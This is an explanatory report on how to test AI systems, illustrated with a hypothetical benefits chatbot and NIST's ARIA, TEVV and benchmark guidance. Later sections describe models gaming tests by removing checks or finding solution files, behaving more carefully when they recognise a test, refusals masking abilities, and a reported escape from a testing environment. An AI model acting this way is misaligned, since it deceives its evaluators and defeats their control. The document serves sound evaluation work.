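Whether a 2% error rate is good also depends on the alternative. If the agency's phone staff get 5% of the same questions wrong, the chatbot is an improvement, but if they get 1% wrong, it doubles the errors. Claims about uplift, the subject of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), always require a comparison with what people can do without AI.

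With these choices made, the claim reads:

> The version of the chatbot released on March 1, with the benefit rules then in force, gives a materially wrong answer to at most 2% of the eligibility questions the public types into the agency's website, and does no worse than the agency's phone staff on the same questions.

A claim this precise can still cover too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The chatbot claim does not cover answers about how to appeal, so it would also be too narrow if wrong answers on that subject caused most of the harm.

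### What "safe", "accurate" and "unbiased" could mean

Each of these words covers several claims, and a system can meet some but fail others. The table lists example claims for the benefits chatbot, using invented numbers, and the best tool for checking each one.

| Promise | A claim that could turn out to be false | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | It gives a materially wrong answer to no more than 2% of eligibility questions | Field test |
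| Accurate | It gets more of 500 set questions right than a rival product does | Benchmark |
| Accurate | Its error rate stays at or below 2% in the month after the rules change | Monitoring |
| Safe | Ten skilled testers, given a week, cannot make it reveal another applicant's details | Red teaming |
| Safe | Eligible people who use it are no less likely to apply than those who phone | Field test |
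| Unbiased | Its answer stays the same when only the applicant's name changes, across 500 pairs of questions | Benchmark |
| Unbiased | Its error rate in Spanish is within one percentage point of its rate in English | Field test |

A chatbot could pass the name test and still give Spanish speakers twice as many wrong answers. It could also pass the language test while being wrong 30% of the time in both languages, so that claim is useful only alongside a limit on overall errors. Federal purchasing rules use "unbiased" in another sense, which concerns ideological neutrality.

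Benchmarks are useful for comparisons, while red teaming is better for finding worst cases. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will run into it. If testers make 400 attempts to extract private data and 40 succeed, the agency has a serious problem, but the result does not show that 10% of users are at risk, because most users are not attacking the chatbot. Even if all 400 attempts failed, a cleverer attacker might still succeed.

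Only a field test can show what people do with the answers. A correct answer in dense legal language might discourage an eligible applicant as much as a wrong one would. Monitoring means repeating some of these measurements after launch. The chatbot needs it because the benefit rules, the users and the rented model can all change.

### NIST's ARIA program

NIST has tried using several of these tools on the same systems. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program has three levels of testing: model testing, red teaming, and field testing (*ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan*, 2024). Model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm that a system can do what its maker says it can. NIST wanted the field tests to show how often an interaction helped or harmed people, and which people.

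Five organizations submitted seven applications for the pilot, according to NIST. The pilot had three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to respect a user's diet, and in Pathfinder it had to give factual travel advice. The scenarios stood in for more serious problems. Revealing the end of a TV series represented leaking private or dangerous information, and making up a landmark represented confidently stating any falsehood.

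NIST (2025) gave each application rules, called guardrails, that it could break either by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content. An application that refused to discuss television at all would therefore have failed. The benefits chatbot likewise needs its companion claim about non-answers, so that it can't pass by refusing to answer.

Annotators then read 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. Field testers rated how accurate the information seemed, whether they trusted the application, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. NIST combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. Its example results cover one application per scenario:

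| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, since each had a different task. But each did worst at a different level of testing, which is a good reason to use all three. Anyone who had run only the model tests, which used fixed prompts, would have thought the travel application nearly faultless. Those tests used very few prompts, though: five for travel, three for television and eight for meals.

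Users and annotators also disagreed. In the field tests, users' questionnaire scores were clearly better than the annotators' scores for the travel and meal applications, but worse for TV Spoilers. The gap suggests but doesn't prove that users' trust in a system can differ from how trustworthy it is, because the two groups answered different questions.

The pilot also shows why the outcome must be well defined. In one set of judgments, annotators were asked whether an application had violated a guardrail, and they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 cases (15%). If the agency's graders were unsure about 15% of its chatbot's answers, they could not tell whether the chatbot had met a 2% limit. They would need a clearer definition of "materially wrong" or more information about each user's circumstances.

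In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

### Whether a test measures what people say it measures

ARIA's stand-ins are convenient, but an application that keeps quiet about the end of a TV series may not be equally careful with a Social Security number. Whether the one is evidence about the other is a question of validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. (NIST's pilot report uses "validity" differently, for how well an application's output suits its intended use.)

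Researchers look for several kinds of evidence. For the benefits chatbot, they would check whether the test questions covered all the main routes to eligibility, including rare ones (content validity), and whether scores predicted errors on the live website (predictive validity). They would also check that scores correlated with those on other good tests of the same skill, but not with something irrelevant such as how politely the chatbot writes (convergent and discriminant validity). Consistency is not enough, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, because a benchmark can give the same score every time while leaving out part of what it should cover. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) proposes borrowing a check from medical licensing exams, which researchers assess by how well the results correlate with doctors' later performance.

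*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent review, found shortcomings in many benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a language model cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445 that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what it was meant to measure, its tasks, how it scored them and what its makers concluded.

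Almost every article had a weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often couldn't tell whether a difference in scores was due to chance.

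At least 27% of the benchmarks relied to some extent on convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions are at hand. Bean and colleagues give the example of a math exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. The agency would make the same mistake if it tested its chatbot on a staff training quiz, because quiz writers tend to choose cases with clear answers.

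Another common fault is accidentally measuring an unintended skill. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, which some models have trouble producing. A chatbot could apply the eligibility rules correctly and still lose marks for writing a sentence when the scoring program accepted only "yes".

The same test score can support a narrow claim about an AI system without supporting a broader one. Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations and applied them to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade school math problems. They judged it generally valid as a measure of grade school math, but less clearly valid as a measure of logical reasoning. Models also did significantly worse on new questions of the same type, probably because the original questions were in their training data.

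The review left out benchmarks that AI companies released without formal peer review, and it can't show whether practice has improved since 2024. Two experts who independently assessed the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact percentages are less reliable than they look. The overall findings are not unusual, though. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including poor validity, misaligned incentives and the risk of gaming.

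### The draft standard for testing

NIST is trying to write a standard that gives general guidance on this kind of testing. On July 29, 2025, it released an outline of a "zero draft" on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). A zero draft is a preliminary standard that NIST writes with public input and then hands to private standards bodies.

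The outline has five clauses. The first three cover scope, references and definitions, the fourth covers the main concepts and the limits of testing, and the fifth covers how an organization should set objectives and run its evaluations. Two appendices would hold worked examples and a catalog of methods. The outline sets no pass marks and requires no particular methods, because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast for them.

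NIST's definitions would clear up some confusion by treating evaluation as the broad category and testing as one strict, repeatable way of doing it. Under these definitions, interviewing people who had used the benefits chatbot would be evaluation but not testing. NIST also concedes that some aims, especially heavily debated ones about ethical behavior, "may never be fully addressable by TEVV methods". An agency that promises an "ethical" chatbot may therefore never be able to turn part of that promise into a testable claim.

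Once the draft is ready, NIST will submit it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. If that committee proposes it and the international subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, accepts it as a project, the usual negotiations will begin, and NIST will have no more say in them than a typical contributor. The resulting standard would be voluntary and could differ considerably from NIST's draft.

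The project was meant to speed things up, but progress has been slow. On July 30, 2026, NIST still listed the TEVV document as a draft outline, a year after releasing that outline. The project's first full draft, released that month, was about documentation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). Work on testing has still continued. Slides by NIST's Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, describe staff drafting the text, and one of the NIST consortium's task groups is devoted to it.

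In the meantime NIST has published a more practical draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which offers a four-stage method for building an assessment from an organization's own objectives. The draft was open for comment until October 6. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, welcomed the approach but cautioned that an organization can complete a process without understanding the evaluation.

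In *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025), the Chamber of Commerce asked NIST for eight changes to the zero draft. Six have already been described, including putting red teaming at the core. The other two were to separate the evaluator's purpose from the threats a system faces, and to add examples for particular sectors and references to existing resources, such as MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems.

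Most of these requests come from computer security, which usually worries about intelligent attackers. They suit a claim such as "nobody can extract another applicant's details" much better than the 2% claim, which concerns ordinary people's everyday questions. The Chamber's proposed severity scale could help with both claims by giving the agency a starting point for deciding which wrong answers are material.

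## Running the tests and working out what the results show

Once the agency has written down its 2% claim, it can start testing. The closest thing to a federal testing manual is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations, in which software puts questions to a model and scores the answers. CAISI released a draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It was apparently still a draft in early December, when NIST's list of CAISI updates showed no final version. However, that list also omits the draft.

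The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. CAISI thinks automated benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable, according to Kristen Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). Eligibility questions mostly fit that description, because the benefit rules determine the right answer.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a companion guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The United States belongs to this network, along with eight other countries and the European Union. The guide is for outside testers who use existing benchmarks, but much of its advice also suits an agency testing its own chatbot.

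### Choosing the questions and fixing the settings

The agency should draw its test questions at random from the eligibility questions that people have typed into its website, after removing personal details. As with the staff training quiz, questions that employees chose would probably be too clear.

Staff will also want to adjust the chatbot's instructions, and they need separate questions for that. Suppose they try 20 versions on the same 500 questions, and every version has a true error rate of 2%. Each will make ten errors on average, but if the results vary independently, the luckiest will typically make about five. Staff would pick that version and report an error rate of 1%, but its error rate on new questions would still average 2%.

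The International Network calls tuning and testing on the same data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for experiments by hand, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test. At those proportions, the agency would need about 1,700 to 2,500 questions to have 500 for the final test. An agency with few questions could reasonably tune on a smaller share.

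Before the final run, staff should fix the settings and write them down, because each of them can change the score.

| Setting | A sensible choice for the chatbot | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions and database | The March 1 release, with version numbers | Nobody can interpret the score later without knowing what produced it |
| Randomness | Same as on the live website | Users will get the same variation; some remains even at the lowest setting |
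| Reasoning effort, meaning how much work the model does before answering | Same as on the live website | More effort usually improves the score but costs more |
| Tools | The benefits database, with no access to the open internet | The live chatbot has the same tools |
| Safeguards | On | Users will encounter them, including any needless refusals |
| Attempts per question | Five | A single attempt can't show whether the chatbot is consistent |

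The agency also has to decide how to combine the five attempts. If a model answers a hard question correctly 30% of the time, its average score on that question is 30%. If evaluators give credit for at least one correct answer in five (pass@5), the model scores 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If they require a majority to be correct, it scores 16%. An applicant usually asks once, so the agency should use the average. An attacker can keep trying until something works, so pass@5 makes more sense for testing whether a model can break into a computer.

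The International Network recommends starting with a small run and reading the transcripts. This can reveal faults in the scoring program before the agency pays for 2,500 answers.

### Checking the grader

Few agencies have enough experts to read 2,500 answers, so evaluators often have a second language model grade them. The grader makes mistakes too, and when the tested model's errors are rare, even a good grader can badly distort the result.

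Suppose the chatbot's true error rate is 2%. The grader catches 90% of the materially wrong answers, but also flags 1% of the acceptable ones. It is right about almost 99% of the answers, yet it will report an error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.01 × 98%, or about 2.8%. The chatbot would seem to miss its target because of the grader's mistakes. An agency that knew how often the grader went wrong could correct for this:

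> true error rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (2.78% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 2%. To estimate the two grader rates, people have to grade a representative sample of the same answers. The agency could have experts read every answer the grader flagged and a random sample of the rest, since reading only the flagged answers would not show the errors the grader missed.

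The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights group, found such checks essential when it tested whether several language models showed racial bias in recommending homes to buyers. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that automated scoring missed made-up content and faulty prompts, which staff found by reading the raw data. The letter also warns that a company can withdraw the model that grades the answers, which breaks the test. The benefits agency should therefore keep a set of expert-graded answers for checking any replacement.

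A faulty answer key causes similar problems. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. AI agents that were confident and right looked overconfident because the key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

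### What ten errors in 500 questions show

Suppose experts check one answer to each of the 500 questions and find ten materially wrong. The error rate in this sample is exactly 2%, just low enough to meet the claim about the chatbot, but a different 500 questions might have produced six errors, or fifteen. The agency should therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests.

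The Wilson interval, published in 1927, is a good choice for counts of errors. If p is the observed error rate, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

> [ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.02 and n = 500, the interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. The true error rate could plausibly be well below the limit or nearly twice the limit, so the test hasn't shown whether the chatbot meets its claim.

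Many evaluators use a simpler textbook formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), which works badly for small tests and rare errors. If a chatbot made no errors on 50 questions, this formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying certainty that the chatbot never makes errors. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to 7.1%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods and found that the usual intervals contain the true value less often than they should when there is little data. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

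The agency could have foreseen that 500 questions were too few. With that many, the upper end of the interval falls below 2% only if the chatbot makes at most three errors. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, would pass only about 26% of the time. With 2,000 questions, a chatbot could make up to 27 errors and still pass, and one with the same 1% error rate would do so about 95% of the time. This calculation, called a power analysis, is best done before anyone pays for the test.

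All these figures assume that the questions are independent, and they may not be. Suppose the 500 questions come in 50 groups of ten, with each group about one benefit rule. If the chatbot has misunderstood a rule, it will probably get several questions in that group wrong, so the tenth question about the rule reveals less than the first. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group:

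> design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ
>
> effective sample = n / design effect

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, and the effective sample is about 179. With 179 in place of 500, the Wilson formula gives an approximate interval of 0.7% to 5.3%, so ten errors are now compatible with a chatbot that gives a materially wrong answer to one question in twenty.

The adjustment can be even larger in practice. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated answers to the same question. The standard error, the usual measure of how much a score varies by chance, grows with the square root of the design effect. Tripling it therefore implies a design effect of nine, so 500 answers would give the agency no more information than about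 56 independent ones.

For more serious failures, such as revealing another applicant's details, the agency would hope to see none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If it planned to allow one failure, it would need about 4,700. Even a rate just under 0.1% could mean nearly 1,000 leaks in a million conversations.

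Smith notes that CAISI's draft recommends reporting uncertainty and making qualified claims. Although "98% accurate" would be much more attractive in a press release, the agency following this advice might write that experts found ten materially wrong answers to 500 questions from its website, an error rate of 2%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 5.3% after allowing for related questions.

### Two meanings of accuracy

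A second NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026), covers the statistics in more depth. It describes methods that evaluators can use but doesn't require any of them. It also distinguishes two things a score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The agency's claim is about whatever the public asks, so it needs generalized accuracy.

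Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain, because they depend on which questions happened to get into the test. If B is the variance between questions, W is the variance between attempts at the same question, n is the number of questions and k is the number of attempts at each, then for independent questions:

> standard error = √( B/n + W/nk )

Only the second term matters for benchmark accuracy. Suppose each source accounts for half the variation in the chatbot's results. One attempt at each of 500 questions gives a standard error for generalized accuracy of 0.63 percentage points. Five attempts at each reduce it to 0.48 points, but asking 2,500 different questions once each would reduce it to 0.28. If the agency can collect only 2,500 answers and wants the most precise estimate, it should therefore use more questions rather than repeat the same ones.

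NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could then be confident that one model did better on the benchmark without knowing whether it would do better on other questions of the same kind.

The report also tries out generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, each system i has an ability a, each question j has a difficulty d, and the probability P of a correct answer follows:

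> log( Pᵢⱼ / (1 − Pᵢⱼ) ) = aᵢ − dⱼ

Mixed models estimate the AI models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, usually assuming that the difficulties follow a bell curve. NIST used them to analyze the results of 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions and would be misleading if these were badly wrong, though the method allows some checks on them.

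It can also reveal problems with the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' own labels. The agency's staff may also be poor judges of which eligibility questions are hard for a chatbot.

Two equal scores can also come from different kinds of failure. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading simple tables and the other about judging logical arguments. When the models tried the same question again, their results varied more on the logic task than on the tables task.

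If the chatbot always fails on the same ten questions, and they all concern separated couples, the agency can send those questions to its staff, but if it fails on a different ten each time, there is no obvious fix. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task, and found that the same agent often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another under identical conditions. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail.

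Across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and the newest models may be more reliable. Still, the agency shouldn't assume that a more accurate model will also be more consistent.

### Leaked questions and shortcuts

A model can do well on a test because its training data contained the questions, a problem known as contamination. The usual sign is a lower score on new questions of the same type, as happened with the GSM8K math problems. The agency could cause a similar problem by taking its test questions from the help page it also loaded into the chatbot's database. The chatbot could then copy the right answers from that page but still fail on a question about someone's own circumstances, such as a husband who moved out in March.

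The main remedy is to keep the test questions private or write new ones. In July, NIST announced a program of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It will start with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. However, outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. Keeping questions private can also fail if evaluators send them to a company's servers and the company later trains on them.

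Models that use tools can also take shortcuts. The International Network lists several, including looking up the answers online, removing checks that their work would fail, and finding solution files left in the test environment. Evaluators can cut off internet access, isolate the environment and search the transcripts for cheating. Steunebrink (2026) says in *How to Create a Benchmark* that audits of widely used benchmarks for AI agents often find test software that agents can exploit, faulty graders, contamination and missing statistical tests.

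Isolating models during testing sometimes fails too. PYMNTS noted reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### Weak attempts to draw out a model's ability

Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, while poor elicitation usually makes it look less capable. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, by improving its instructions, giving it suitable tools or allowing it more time. If a model fails a hacking task because the instructions were ambiguous, the failure is weak evidence that it can't hack.

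Transcripts often show when a score understates what a model can do. The model may have misread the task, refused to try, or found the right answer but written it in the wrong format. A score far below the one the developer reported is another warning sign. The International Network points evaluators to work by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when testers gave them larger budgets. A low score from a test with a small budget may therefore reflect the budget more than the model's ability.

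Refusals can hide dangerous abilities during testing. A model that declines to help with a cyberattack may still be able to help, and someone else may find a way around the refusal. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Executive Gov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

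The benefits agency could make the opposite mistake by testing the chatbot at high reasoning effort and then running the website at low effort to save money. The test would then overstate the accuracy of the answers the public gets.

### Easy benchmarks and changing systems

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. If 3% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect system would score 97%. A gap between two models at 96% and 97% could come entirely from how they handled the faulty questions. Steunebrink recommends choosing tasks that are still difficult for today's best models, and reporting where a system fails as well as its average score.

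Saturation would not be a problem for the agency's 2% test, because the agency wants a nearly perfect score on typical questions. It is a bigger problem in tests for dangerous capabilities. If every new model passes a test of basic hacking skills, the test can no longer distinguish a model that helps amateurs a little from one that can break into a power company.

Updates can also make a result out of date. Suppose the AI company replaces the chatbot's model in June, and errors on the same 500 questions rise from 10 to 20. The rise may not be due to chance, even though the two Wilson intervals (1.1% to 3.6% and 2.6% to 6.1%) overlap. The agency would learn more by looking only at the questions where the two versions differ. Suppose the new version gets 14 questions wrong that the old one got right, and corrects four of the old errors. If the versions were equally good and the questions independent,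 a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. This comparison requires the old answers, so the agency should keep them.

A model can also get worse without a new release. The International Network warns that the company serving it may compress it to save money or reduce the amount of text it can handle at once. Running a small fixed set of questions every week would reveal a large drop in performance, but not a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%. NIST still lists as an open question how well tests before launch predict a system's performance afterward.

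### Models that recognize a test

Models sometimes behave differently when something in the input suggests that they are being tested. A model might be more careful during an evaluation than with the public, and its test results would then make it look safer than it is.

Models sometimes write that a task looks like a test. The International Network asks evaluators to report such cases and discuss how they affect the result, but warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Measuring this unstated recognition is an open research problem.

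Evaluators can remove obvious clues that the model is being tested, such as invented names and suspiciously tidy questions, and see whether its behavior changes. The agency has an advantage because its questions came from real users. Somebody testing whether a model would help with a serious crime has to invent the situation, which is much harder to make convincing.

### Why finding nothing is weaker evidence

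If an attack makes a system leak an applicant's details, other testers can confirm the leak by repeating the attack, but a failed attack may only mean that nobody tried the right method. Poor elicitation, a grader that misses failures, and a model that recognizes the test can all make a dangerous system look safe.

How reassuring the result should be depends on how likely the test was to find the danger. Let q be the probability, before testing, that the danger exists, and s the probability that the test would find it if it did. If the test never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result:

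> probability that the danger exists = q(1 − s) / [ q(1 − s) + 1 − q ]

Suppose q, the probability before testing that the danger exists, is 50%. If the test would find an existing danger 95% of the time, a clean result reduces the probability to about 5%. If the test would find it only 60% of the time, a clean result still leaves a probability of about 29%. A confirmed discovery would raise the probability to 100% in both cases.

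Evaluators seldom know s, the chance that their testing would find a flaw if there were one, but they can get some idea of it by planting a flaw. The agency could build a copy of the chatbot with a deliberate leak and see how many of its ten testers find it. If six do, and each tester's chance is independent of the others', all ten would miss such a leak only about once in 10,000 tests. However, testers who learned the same techniques tend to miss the same flaws, so ten reports of no leak may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. The real flaw may also be harder to find than the planted one.

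## The shared facilities, data and access that testing needs

A federal agency could pay for 2,500 test questions, a panel of expert graders and a copy of its benefits chatbot with a planted leak. The next agency with a similar chatbot would have to pay for all of it again. Neither agency could examine the internals of the model it rents without the AI company's help. A national testing infrastructure would supply what testers can't afford or obtain on their own. It would need at least seven parts.

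| Part | What it would do for the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|
| Testbeds | Let the agency try the chatbot on realistic cases before the public uses it |
| Protected test data | Keep the questions out of models' training data and applicants' details out of strangers' hands |
| Reference tools | Let two laboratories run the same test and get comparable scores |
| Computing power | Allow enough attempts at enough questions |
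| Secure rooms | Let testers examine a model that its maker won't release, or work on secret threats |
| Trained staff | Write the questions, grade the answers and notice when a test has gone wrong |
| A way to share results | Save the next agency from starting again |

The United States has some of each, but often in small amounts or for another purpose.

### Testbeds and protected test data

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which opened in July, is the nearest thing to a general-purpose federal testbed. According to the program's road map (NIST, 2026), organizations can take part as data providers, which supply an original dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, or as model providers, which submit models. NIST runs the models on the data, so data providers learn which model does best and model providers learn how their models compare with others.

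NIST wants AITE to cover hundreds of tasks eventually, but it launched with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the tests: controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons), assessing variants in the human genome, and recognizing public safety events by sight. NIST will add very few tests and models in the current phase. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

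The benefits agency could offer its questions as a dataset, but in the early phases NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add. Even if NIST added the questions, a score for the underlying model wouldn't account for the agency's own instructions and database. A closed testbed also needs to limit submissions, because even when the questions are secret, a company could submit 20 versions of a model and advertise the best score, which may be due to luck.

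The National Science Foundation's testbeds, in fields such as agriculture and transportation, are closer to field tests. They matter most for AI that controls machines, since a farm robot that works in a simulation can still get stuck in mud. NIST has centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure. In August, NIST (2026) announced that these centers would carry out two of its projects for the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI.

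The Department of Energy's role in this kind of testing is less clear. President Biden's 2023 order told NIST to work with the department and the National Science Foundation to make testing environments available, according to NIST's *Launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks*, but President Trump revoked that order. The department's Argonne National Laboratory has an AI Testbed, but scientists use it to try out new kinds of AI chips, not to find out whether a chatbot gives good advice. A Senate bill would create testbeds run jointly by all three agencies.

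None of the fields mentioned so far involves advising the public about benefits or medicines. This is a serious gap because people who get such advice often can't tell when it is wrong.

### Tools, computing power and secure rooms

Free testing software already exists. NIST released Dioptra in July 2024 to help developers and users measure how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. The same year, Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a general framework for evaluating language models. Inspect separates a test into a set of questions, a procedure for getting answers, and a method of scoring them. If the benefits agency wrote its test in Inspect, another laboratory could rerun it or change only the model being tested. Inspect suits the agency's 2% claim better than Dioptra because the claim concerns ordinary questions, not attacks.

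Neither tool can show whether its users are good at testing. In other fields, NIST helps by selling reference materials. Food laboratories can buy jars of peanut butter whose contents NIST has measured, and check their instruments against its figures. An equivalent for AI would be a set of models with planted flaws of known size. A laboratory that missed most of the flaws would have reason to doubt its clean results on real models.

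Computing power becomes expensive when evaluators test agents on long tasks. Suppose, using invented prices, that one attempt costs $10 and evaluators make five attempts at each of 500 tasks. Testing one model costs $25,000, and testing ten models four times a year costs $1 million. If the evaluators allow $100 per attempt, to give the models a fairer chance to show what they can do, the annual cost rises to $10 million, CAISI's entire budget.

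Most of the federal effort to widen access to computing is for scientists in general, so someone who wants to test a chatbot may have to compete for time with someone who wants to model proteins. NSF is setting up state and regional hubs for researchers, students and educators, and a new center is meant to expand access further (Kelley 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*). The National AI Research Resource also offers shared computers and datasets, and Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that it has $30 million in new funding.

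Secure rooms for testing AI exist mainly for national security work. CAISI's agreements with AI companies, for example, support testing in classified settings. Executive Gov notes that experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. A university team studying whether a chatbot misleads disabled applicants would probably not be allowed to use these rooms, even if the AI company were willing to let it examine the model.

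### The NIST AI Consortium

The NIST AI Consortium is a way of sharing methods and expertise. It began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and in May 2026 NIST renamed it, invited new members and turned its attention toward measurement, innovation and adoption. NIST gave it six task groups:

- **TEVV Zero Draft** works on the preliminary standard for testing.
- **Annotation for AI Risks & Validity** is developing a toolkit for ARIA, the program that tested travel, television and meal-planning applications.
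- **AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods** collects and ranks the gaps and open questions in the field.
- **Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)** works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on problems such as flawed reasoning and leaks of sensitive information, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence.
- **AI Documentation Cards** writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
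- **Chemical and Biological Security**, which NIST revived from the old consortium, shares methods for measuring those risks.

An organization joins by sending a letter of interest that describes its technical capabilities, and NIST accepts qualified applicants in the order they apply. New members then sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), while existing members sign an amendment accepting the changes. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a joint project, but it can't give its partners money. This favors organizations that can afford to lend their own experts. A large software company can probably spare an engineer for a day a week more easily than a disability rights group can, though the group may know more about how a benefits chatbot fails.

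The consortium can help the agency write a better test, but running it is still up to the agency. Agencies also have no obvious place to pool what they find. If one discovers that its chatbot fails on questions about separated couples, the others may learn of the problem only when their own chatbots fail in the same way.

### What a tester needs to see

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports solid agreement among academics that deeper access to a model and its maker allows more scrutiny. The table sets out the main levels of access.

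| Access | What the tester gets | What it can establish | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only ("black-box") | The system as users meet it | How often it gives wrong answers to a defined set of questions | Why it fails, and what it could do if it stopped refusing |
| Reduced safeguards | A version that refuses less or not at all | Whether a dangerous ability lies behind the refusals | Abilities that the tester's questions failed to bring out |
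| Internal workings ("white-box") | The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its calculations as it answers | Whether small changes to the model bring out other abilities or behavior | What the company knew and did |
| Company documents ("outside-the-box") | Training records, internal test results, incident reports | Whether the test questions were in the training data, and how the company handled known faults | Whether the documents are complete |

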